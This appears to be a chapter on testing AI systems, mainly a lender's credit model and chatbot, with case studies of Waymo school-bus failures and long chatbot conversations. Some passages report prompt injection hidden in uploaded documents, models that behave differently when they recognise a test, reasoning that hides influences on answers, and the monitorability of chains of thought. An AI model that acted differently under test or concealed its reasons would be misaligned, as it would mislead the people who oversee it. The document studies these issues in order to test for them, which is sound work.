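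The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it, and that some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. The trade makes sense for a device whose errors soon become visible and do little harm in the meantime. It is much riskier where outcomes take years to appear, or where acting on the output can change the record needed to detect a mistake, as with sepsis alerts.

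## Testing unusual scenarios

An *unusual scenario*, or edge case, is a situation that is rare or absent in ordinary test data but can occur in use. Monitoring can detect gradual changes in the lender's applicants, but it won't show how the model handles a single unusual application. If a situation arises once in 10,000 applications, a test set of 1,000 past loans has only about a 10% chance of containing it, and one loan isn't enough to measure an error rate. Testers therefore have to look for unusual scenarios or construct them.

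### Rare, out-of-scope and hostile inputs

Unusual scenarios come in four kinds:

- A *rare input* has an uncommon value, such as an applicant aged 97.
- A *rare combination* consists of ordinary conditions. Self-employment, a recent move and a recent change of surname are all common enough. If each applied to 5% of applicants independently, one applicant in 8,000 would have all three. The lender's software might then search for credit records under the wrong name and address, find none, and enter the applicant's debts as zero.
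- An *out-of-scope request* falls outside the intended use, as when somebody applies for money to open a restaurant on the personal loan form.
- An *adversarial input* comes from somebody who wants the system to fail. An applicant might try different incomes until the model approves one, or upload a bank statement with instructions to the chatbot hidden in white text.

The lender can at least try to estimate how often each situation occurs, except for adversarial inputs. Adversaries choose an input because it works, then reuse it and tell other people about it, so a failure rate measured on past applications is a poor guide to what they will do. The lender instead has to specify the adversaries' effort and access when making a claim about them. For example, it could claim that three testers with unlimited attempts each spent 40 hours trying to get a fraudulent application approved, and failed.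 This is narrower than a claim about all fraud, but another tester could refute it.

### What the system should do

In many unusual scenarios, the best output is not a prediction. The test plan has to state the desired behaviour in advance, along with the tolerance band.

| Scenario | Desired behaviour | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The applicant is 97 and the old data contain nobody similar | Abstain from scoring and pass the file to a loan officer | A confident score |
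| A surgeon enters an income of $20,000 | Ask whether the figure is monthly | A refusal |
| A customer tells the chatbot about suicidal thoughts | Give crisis contacts and hand over to a trained person | More advice about repayments |
| The credit agency's service returns no data | Stop processing and tell applicants about the delay | Treating everyone as free of debt |

Loan software can stop safely just by doing nothing for an hour, but a driverless car on a motorway has to find somewhere to stop.

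A model that passed every file to a loan officer would satisfy the first row but be useless, so the lender should also test ordinary applications and require that the model hand over no more than, say, 2% of them. When the model is supposed to hand over a file, the test should continue until the officer has made a decision, because an officer who receives a file with no explanation may just approve it.

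### How testers find scenarios

*Hazard analysis* starts with a harm and works back to its possible causes. The lender's staff could take each item on the application and ask what would happen if it were missing, far too high, out of date or about somebody else. The last question may lead them to a scenario they had never considered, in which two applicants share a name and date of birth and the model receives the other's debts. The method is limited by what the people in the room can imagine.

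The lender can use incident records to find test scenarios that nobody imagined. These records include complaints, successful appeals, cases where staff overruled the model, and reports of other companies' failures. But they contain only failures that somebody noticed. For example, someone the model wrongly refuses may go to another lender without complaining.

Testers can also combine conditions systematically. Suppose they choose five, such as type of employment and housing, with four values each. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen applications are enough to include every *pair* of values from different conditions, and 64 are enough to include every set of three. If most faults depend on only two or three conditions, this greatly reduces the testing needed, but it could easily miss a fault that depends on four. Testers also have to remove impossible combinations, such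 as a retired 19-year-old.

Simulation is useful where real trials would be slow or dangerous. Engineers testing a self-driving car can simulate a child stepping out from behind a bus thousands of times, at different speeds and in different light, without risk to anyone. But the results depend on how realistic the simulation is. If the other simulated drivers always obey the law, the tests can't show how the car responds to a driver who breaks it.

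An *automated search* repeatedly changes an input to bring the system closer to failure. It can find faults that random testing would probably miss, but the number it finds isn't a failure rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others because it didn't try the inputs that cause them.

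Published safety tests for AI make little use of the more open-ended methods. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks, mostly with fixed prompts. Another 33 look for new examples of anticipated risks, and only two were likely to reveal entirely unforeseen ones. The researchers sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative, but reclassifying a few disputed cases would not change the overall pattern.

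### Testing when nobody knows the right answer

When the lender makes up an unusual application, it may not know whether the applicant would repay. A *metamorphic test* avoids this problem by checking how two outputs relate to each other, rather than whether either output is correct.

| Change to an application | Expected relation between the two scores |
| --- | --- |
| List the same debts in a different order | Same predicted risk of default |
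| Enter $4,000 a month instead of $48,000 a year | Same predicted risk |
| Raise the income and leave everything else alone | Risk does not rise |
| Add a missed payment | Risk does not fall |

Suppose the lender takes 5,000 applications from 2024, raises every income by 10%, and scores both versions. The predicted risk goes up for 60 applicants, and nine of them go from approved to flagged. The increase moved all nine incomes above $150,000. The old data contained very few loans at that income level, and several of them happened to default. If raising income alone should never raise predicted risk, at least one of the two scores for each of the nine must be wrong.

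The lender needed no loan outcomes for this test, so it could include the applicants its staff had turned down, who are missing from its other tests. It also didn't have to guess whether the extra 10% would have kept anyone from defaulting.

The expected relation is an assumption and can be wrong. For example, an unusually high income for someone's job may mean they are lying, so a fraud model could be right to raise its score. Metamorphic tests are good at finding faults, but passing them is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that gave every applicant the same high score would satisfy all four relations. The paired-prompt test of the lender's chatbot is also a metamorphic test, and its expected relation is that fluent and less fluent customers get equally good answers.

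### The rule of three

A system may pass every test and still fail in use. If it fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%, which allows 1,000 failures a day in a system used a million times daily. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but these tests can't establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about three million clean tests.

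One failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.16%. After fixing the fault, a team needs new tests to restore the 0.1% bound. It will naturally rerun the same 3,000 tests and report a clean record, but that record doesn't restore the bound because the team has adjusted the system to pass those tests.

The rule also requires the tests to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 100 scenarios, each worded 30 ways. If the system nearly always passes or fails all the wordings of a scenario together, the effective n is closer to 100 and the bound is about 3%. The tests must also come from the same mix of situations as real use, and whoever checks the outputs must notice every failure.

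### From failure rates to a number of failures

Testers usually include far more unusual scenarios than occur in real use, because otherwise they would learn almost nothing about them. To estimate the overall failure rate in use, they have to weight each scenario by how often it occurs:

overall failure rate = Σ fᵢrᵢ

where fᵢ is the frequency of scenario i and rᵢ is the failure rate in that scenario. The figures below are invented for a chatbot like the lender's.

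| Conversation | Number per million | Failure rate | Failures per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary questions | 989,900 | 0.01% | 99 |
| Questions about a dead relative's loan | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| Customer mentions suicidal thoughts | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 319 |

Most of the failures occur in conversations with bereaved relatives, which make up only 1% of the total. The smallest number in the last column may still be the most urgent, because those 20 failures could lead to deaths. A count of failures doesn't measure severity, which has to be recorded separately, and only 36 of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between levels of harm.

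Yu and colleagues suggest a similar calculation for safety benchmarks. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, refused 97.8% of benchmark requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Such requests made up 0.05% and 0.14% of real requests, respectively, so the model would fail about 11 and 69 times per million requests, a sixfold difference despite similar refusal rates. The calculation assumes that benchmark requests are about as hard to handle as real ones of the same kind, which may not be true.

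The frequency of a scenario is often a guess. If the lender's chatbot is new, staff might estimate that questions about a dead relative's loan will make up anywhere from 0.2% to 5% of conversations. The estimated total then ranges from about 160 to about 1,100 failures per million conversations. A month of real conversations would narrow that range, but more tests of the same scenario would only measure its 2% failure rate more precisely.

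The table also leaves out every scenario that nobody listed. The Good–Turing method estimates how common these are. The lender reads a random sample of conversations, sorts them into types, and divides the number of types that appeared exactly once by the sample size. If 25 types appeared once in 5,000 conversations, about 0.5% of future conversations will be of types not in the sample. That is 5,000 per million, and if the chatbot failed in a tenth of them, there would be 500 more failures, which exceeds the total in the table. But the method doesn't estimate the failure rate, and its result depends on how finely staff divide the types.

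### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a request that got a harmless answer in a test may still have a one in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful one. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of requests of the kind expected in use.
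2. Estimate the probability p that each request produces the unwanted output, by collecting many answers or by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to words.
3. Take the ten requests with the highest p, convert each p to the score −ln(−ln p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer requests.

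The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Suppose p is at least 0.01% for the riskiest 1% of requests, and at least 0.1% for the riskiest 0.1%. Between these points, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Along the line, it falls by another quarter each time requests become ten times rarer. The forecast for the riskiest request in 10,000 is then about 0.6%, and for the riskiest in 100,000 about 2%.

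The total risk can be high even when no single request looks dangerous. It is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

so if 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the requests instead of the riskiest ten. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with whole answers, the method predicted whether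 the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of attempts, and was correct 75% of the time.

An error of a factor of ten is acceptable for deciding whether a danger deserves attention, but not for showing that a failure rate is below 0.1%. The method also depends on strong assumptions. The test requests must come from the same distribution as real ones, and users must not adapt their requests to the model's answers, as determined adversaries do. The ten riskiest requests must already show how the extremes behave, and another sample might give a different line. Jones and colleagues expect the forecasts to work for much larger numbers of requests, but tested them only up to about 1,000 times the sample size. With a sample of 1,000, a chatbot that receives a million requests a day would reach that limit on its first day. And if the sample contains nobody asking about a dead relative's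 loan, the forecast doesn't cover such people.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped at such a bus in Atlanta, then drove around the front of it while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's software had driven more than 100 million miles by July and was adding about two million a week.

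In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the behaviour to an interaction between an older feature, which kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and a new way of predicting what other road users would do. Waymo released the new prediction method on 20 August and deployed it widely in mid-September. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, but after the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on.

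Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. The new release was in wide use for about eight weeks, or roughly 16 million miles, so there was about one citation per 1.3 million miles. At that rate, a test drive of a million miles would have had almost an even chance of producing no citations. Mileage is a poor measure here because very few miles include a stopped school bus. A few hundred staged encounters would have been more informative. The 100 million earlier miles could not support a claim about the new release either, since they were driven with software that did not have the fault.

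Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after "successful validation", according to the recall report. On 24 November, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had fixed the software. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving when buses pick up and drop off students.

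The violations continued after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

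The car stopped and asked a person, as a designer might want from a system that is unsure. It would have passed a test that ended there. The fix in the recall report changed how the software weighed staying still against getting out of the way, so it would not have prevented a wrong answer from a remote worker. A test of the fix therefore has to check that the car stays still until the bus has retracted its arm, no matter which person or program makes the decision.

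Five other vehicles passed the bus that morning, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall. That comparison is relevant to whether robotaxis make the roads safer overall, but it doesn't show that they obey this law.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix was adequate. The regulator said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had completed the fix (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Both statements can be true, but the period since March includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. NHTSA has not yet determined what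 caused the later incidents.

Two recalls showed gaps beyond school buses. A recall notice from NHTSA (2026) in May covered 3,791 Waymo vehicles that might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Another from NHTSA (2026) in June covered 3,871 that might enter closed construction zones on freeways. Floods and roadworks are uncommon per mile, but a large fleet will meet them regularly.

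### Two safety standards

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. They may come from a design that can't cope with a situation or from foreseeable misuse, but not from deliberate attacks, which fall under other standards. The school bus fault fits this description, since Waymo reported that the cars' sensors were working fully. The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The interaction between Waymo's two software features was an unknown hazardous scenario until engineers identified it in October 2025.

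UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous products, including driverless cars. It requires a structured argument that the product is safe, with evidence for each claim, but it doesn't set a number of test miles or a maximum failure rate. Developers must also choose indicators that would show, after release, that a claim in the argument has become false. An obvious indicator for the claim that a car stays stopped for school buses would be the number of violations per encounter, which would be worth rechecking after each new software release.

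The recall report mentions neither standard, so it doesn't show whether Waymo followed them. Both would have directed engineers towards the right questions, but developers can't use either one to determine how often an unlisted scenario occurs or when the search for new ones is complete.

### Long conversations with chatbots

Rare combinations can also arise within a single chatbot conversation, because a message's meaning may depend on something the user wrote an hour earlier. Most safety tests can't detect failures that depend on earlier messages. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 143 (68%) use single-turn exchanges, in which the model receives one message and gives one answer.

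OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. A single-turn test would miss this later failure because it records only the first response.

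Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company's latest models remained more than 95% reliable in a new test with difficult long conversations. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to cause failures, and it warns that error rates on its hard tests don't represent ordinary use. Even if the failure rate among real users is much lower than 5%, the number of people affected could be large. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It cautions that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly.

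OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further progress. In long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. Whether that means a relative increase or percentage points, the earlier rate on this test was at most 67%, because the new rate can't exceed 100%. The 95% must therefore come from an easier test or different scoring, so the two results don't form a trend. The company also tested dangers that become clear only across separate conversations. When it gave ChatGPT short notes on earlier warning signs, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Without the rates before and after, outsiders can't tell how many failures remain.

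The lender can test its own chatbot by placing the same message at different points in a conversation. A customer who writes "I can't see a way out of this debt" should get the same offer of help whether it is the second message or the eightieth. This is a metamorphic test, so testers don't have to agree on the ideal answer. The lender should also count failures per conversation as well as per message. If each message has a 0.1% chance of failure and failures are independent, a conversation of 100 messages has a 9.5% chance of at least one failure. The chance is higher if the safeguards weaken as the conversation continues.

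### Models that recognise tests

The rule of three and the forecasts of rare behaviour both assume that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. That assumption is undermined by evidence that language models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body. If a model behaves differently in use, 3,000 tests without a failure put an upper bound only on its failure rate in tests, and its failure rate in use could be higher or lower.

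*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study for OpenAI, compared models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The models were working on long tasks in which they came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of the common worry that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test changed the results, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test even though it would have behaved safely in a similar situation in real use.

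This result covers only six models and one kind of test, so it doesn't establish that tests generally exaggerate the danger. Since the gap can go either way, the lender can't correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin to its chatbot's test results. It can make its tests more like real conversations and have staff review a random sample of real ones. If they read 3,000 and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate in actual use. But with 100 suicidal customers per million conversations, that sample would probably not include any, so the lender would still need constructed tests for the conversations where a failure could do the most harm.

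## Testing explanations

When the lender refuses an application, it sends the applicant a letter with a reason. The reason is a claim about the model, and a test can show that it is false even if the refusal was correct. If the model refused somebody because of large debts but the letter gives a short employment history as the reason, the applicant may stay in an unwanted job for a year and be no closer to a loan.

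To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model uses only income and debt, both in thousands of dollars, and approves an application if

2 × income − 3 × debt ≥ 40

An applicant with an income of 50 and debts of 25 scores 100 − 75 = 25, so the model refuses the loan. Three quite different things could count as an explanation:

| Kind of explanation | Example for this applicant | What it claims |
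| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance scores | Compared with the average applicant, you lost 20 points for income and 15 for debt | How much each input mattered |
| Counterfactual explanation | With debts of 20 instead of 25, you would have got the loan | What change would alter the outcome |
| Written reasons | A language model writes that repayments would leave you too little to live on | Which considerations led to the output |

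Explanations can be tested for three properties. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. *Stability* means that nearly identical cases get similar explanations. *Usefulness* depends on who receives the explanation and what they need to do with it. An explanation can have one of these properties without the others. If a lender told every refused applicant "your debts are too high", the explanation would be stable but false for people with no debts. The complete formula of a model with 1,000 inputs would be faithful but useless to nearly everyone.

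### Resubmitting the application

The lender's letter tells the applicant to cut debt by 5. To test this, staff resubmit the same application with debts of 20. The score is 100 − 60 = 40, exactly enough for approval. If the model had rejected the second application, the letter's advice would have been wrong.

One approval is weak evidence, because a letter that gave the required cut as 15 would also have passed. If 5 is meant to be the smallest cut that works, the lender should also test a slightly smaller one. With debts of 21, the score is 37 and the model should still refuse.

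The lender can turn this into a testable claim about all its letters, for instance that the stated change leads to approval for at least 95% of refused applicants. Suppose staff draw 300 letters at random, make the stated changes, and get 294 approvals. That is 98%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 96% to 99%, which supports the claim. The test needs no loan outcomes, and it works even if nobody can read the model's calculations.

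A counterfactual explanation can be true but poor. Raising income by 7.5 would also bring this applicant to 40, so the lender could truthfully cite either higher income or lower debt, and has to decide which to mention. A letter could even truthfully name a change that nobody can make, such as being five years older.

The test changes only one input, but an applicant who acts on the letter may change several. If they repay the 5 from savings and the real model also uses savings as an input, it may reject them again. The lender may also have moved the threshold to 45 by the time they reapply. The letter was true when the lender sent it, but the applicant will reasonably feel misled. The lender could state how long the advice holds, or promise to apply the old threshold for six months.

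### Changing the inputs named as important

Importance scores don't predict a particular decision, so testing them takes more steps. The tester replaces the highest-scoring input with a reference value, such as its average, and records how much the output changes. The tester then does the same with a randomly chosen input, and repeats both steps for many applications. If the scores are faithful, replacing the highest-scoring input should usually change the output more than replacing a random one.

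Removing an input is difficult because the software needs some number in its place. If the lender enters an income of zero, the application may combine no income with a $300,000 mortgage, a combination that did not appear in the model's training data. The output for such an *unrealistic altered input* may be mostly an accident of training, so the tester can't tell whether it changed because income mattered or because the application was unrealistic. Covering part of a photograph with a black square causes the same problem.

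The lender could instead replace each applicant's income with that of a real applicant who has the same occupation, age and address. The resulting applications look realistic, but the new incomes may be so close to the originals that income seems unimportant even if the model relies on it heavily. Training a new model without income avoids strange inputs, but it tests a different model, which may infer income from occupation. I expect no single method to be reliable on its own, so the lender should try at least two and report whether the conclusion changes.

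Changing one input at a time also misses reasons that overlap. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has been bankrupt or has missed three payments, and both are true of an applicant. The model still refuses the applicant if testers change only one of these facts, so neither appears to matter. Testers can find such cases by changing inputs in pairs.

Explanation methods also give different results from one another, sometimes because they measure different things. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 60 and debts of 20, for a score of 60. The refused applicant scores 35 points lower, with 20 points lost for income and 15 for debt, so income is the larger factor. But people who only just qualified have an average income of 50 and debts of 20, and compared with them, the applicant loses nothing for income and 15 points for debt. Both results are correct, and the applicant would learn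 something different from each. An importance score therefore needs to be reported with the comparison it is based on, just as an error rate needs to be reported with its population.

### Randomising the model

In image recognition, importance scores are often presented as a *saliency map*, a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered most. Even a convincing outline of a bird does not show that the classifier has learned anything about birds, because a program that only detects edges would outline the bird too.

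Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a model's learned numbers, called weights or parameters, with random ones and compared the new maps with the old. One version randomised the layers cumulatively, and another randomised a single layer and left the rest unchanged. A method that explains what the model learned should give a different map once the learned weights are replaced. For the lender's formula, replacing the weights 2 and −3 with random numbers should change the importance scores.

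A second check compares the original model with one trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a bird might be labeled "truck". *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps Adebayo and colleagues found to be independent of the model's parameters and training data. The finding is more troubling because those methods had done well on other measures.

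Later work weakened the conclusions about particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and ordinary backpropagation both passed. The outcome of a randomisation test therefore depends partly on the images, probably because maps for a trained and an untrained model may both highlight the same object when it is the only prominent one in a photograph.

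A randomisation test can expose an explanation that ignores the model, but passing it doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful. For example, a method that reported the lender's weights with the signs reversed would respond to every change in the model and still be wrong, because debt would appear to help.

### Near-identical cases

To test stability, the lender gives the system two nearly identical applications. With an income of 50.1 instead of 50, the applicant in the example needs to cut debt by about 4.9 instead of 5. If the letter for the second application gave a different reason, staff would have reason to investigate.

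Testers should first run the explanation method several times on the same application. Some methods draw random samples of altered inputs, so their scores can vary even when the application and the model stay the same. Drawing more samples will usually reduce this variation.

When two similar applicants receive different explanations, the cause may be the model rather than the explanation method. Suppose the model relies mainly on debt for incomes below 50 and on job history for incomes above it. Applicants earning 49.9 and 50.1 would then be refused for different reasons, and an explanation that hid this difference would be less faithful to the model. Applicants would find such a rule hard to accept, which may be a good reason to change the model.

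### A language model's written reasons

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before giving an answer. These steps may leave out something the model relied on, even though they read like a record of how it reached the answer.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two models' chains of thought acknowledged hints that changed their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included an expert's supposed opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length and detail did not indicate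 honesty.

Other researchers got much higher figures for the same model. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young measured 75%, and suggests that the hints in the newer study were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the definition of acknowledgement was broader. Because the results range from 39% to 75%, a single figure would be a misleading measure of DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness.

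Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer after one of five kinds of written hint. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. The method of scoring mattered a great deal:

| Hint | Acknowledged, main scorer | Acknowledged, second scorer |
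| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The main scorer was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second method first searched for telltale phrases and counted any match as an acknowledgement, then passed the remaining cases to three other language models. If a model writes that a professor favours B, claims to work the problem out independently, and picks B, the phrase search would count this as faithful, though the model has mentioned the hint without admitting its influence. The two methods also ranked models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the second method and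 seventh under the main one.

People who use a chatbot often see only its final answer. In a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, which seems too strong to me because the prompt told models to select one answer, and a brief reply has little room for disclosures. Either way, customers who can't see the reasoning miss any acknowledgement that appears only there.

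The study has other weaknesses. Each model answered each version of a question only once, so some switches may have been chance, and a model would then count as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had not affected its answer. The study also did not check its scorers against human labels. More fundamentally, a planted hint tests only an influence that the researcher already knows about, so a model that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences on its answer.

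Another test alters the chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young summarises, cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer never changes, the model probably didn't need the written steps to reach it. The results varied considerably between tasks, which is a reason to test explanations on the task where people will use them.

The lender could plant its own hint. Suppose its chatbot recommends repayment plans, and staff add a line to its instructions saying that one plan earns the lender more. They then ask the same 200 questions with and without the line. If the recommendation switches to the more profitable plan in 40 cases, but the explanation mentions profit in only two of them, customers are getting a misleading reason. Staff should also run the unchanged version twice to see how often recommendations switch by chance.

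Research in late 2026 has moved towards *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can identify relevant features of a model's behaviour. This is a weaker demand than faithfulness, because a chain of thought may omit many influences and still reveal that a model is about to do something harmful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) examines two indirect measures of monitorability: how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how far they can control what the reasoning contains. Models whose underlying training made them better at predicting text were also better at reasoning without writing it down, as were models with some design changes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and training on text written by other models could increase control over the reasoning.

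Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning doesn't necessarily do so, and control over its reasoning is not evidence of deception. Still, they conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more capable. An organisation that relies on written reasoning as evidence should therefore repeat the tests with each new model.

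The trend may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. It improved monitorability in three models after researchers had deliberately made their reasoning harder to monitor, and it helped monitors predict unsafe answers from other models. But reasoning that is consistent with an answer can still conceal its cause. A monitor that reads an argument for plan B can predict that the chatbot will recommend plan B, even if the chatbot chose B for its profit.

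### Whether explanations help people decide

One way to test whether explanations are useful is to have people predict the model's output. The lender could show one group of loan officers explanations of earlier decisions, then have that group and a second group predict the model's decisions on the same 20 new applications. If the first group predicts 17 decisions correctly on average and the second 14, the first group has learned something about the model from the explanations.

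The new applications need to include some surprising decisions. If the model always refuses people with enormous debts, officers can predict that from common sense, and the explanations will seem useless. If the test shows an explanation of the decision that officers must predict, its wording may give the decision away. Good predictions also don't prove that the explanations are faithful to the model. Officers may predict decisions fairly well from income even if the model actually relies on postcodes, because the two are related.

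Understanding a model is also different from making better decisions with it. For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether somebody earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was correct about 67% to 76% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

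The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone (p = 0.03). An exploratory analysis found that they followed wrong predictions more often too, by at least as much as right ones. Invented figures for loan officers who review 100 files show how this can leave accuracy unchanged:

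| | Prediction alone | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions followed, of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong predictions followed, of 20 | 10 | 14 |
| All predictions followed | 82 | 90 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |

The four extra good decisions cancel out the four extra bad ones, and officers have become less likely to catch the model's mistakes. A manager who measured only trust would still call the explanations a success.

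As with a small fairness test, a p-value of 0.44 doesn't rule out a modest improvement. The participants were also amateurs. Because nobody tested whether GPT-4o's explanations were faithful, the study is better evidence about plausible explanations than about true ones.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, is more favourable, finding that AI assistance improved human performance more when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). However, it compares studies that may differ in other ways, and it measures improvement over people working without AI. When the AI is better than the person, anything that encourages reliance can produce such an improvement, even if people can't tell good advice from bad. On average, people and AI together still did not outperform the better of the two working alone.

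*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments in which people already had the AI's prediction, which is a stricter comparison. All three types of explanation improved people's decisions when they tried to identify deceptive texts. Whether explanations help seems to depend on the task. Highlighting suspicious words directs a reader to evidence they can check. If a loan is refused for debts of 25, that explanation helps an officer who has a bank statement showing that the applicant has repaid 10. Without the statement, the officer can only agree or disagree.

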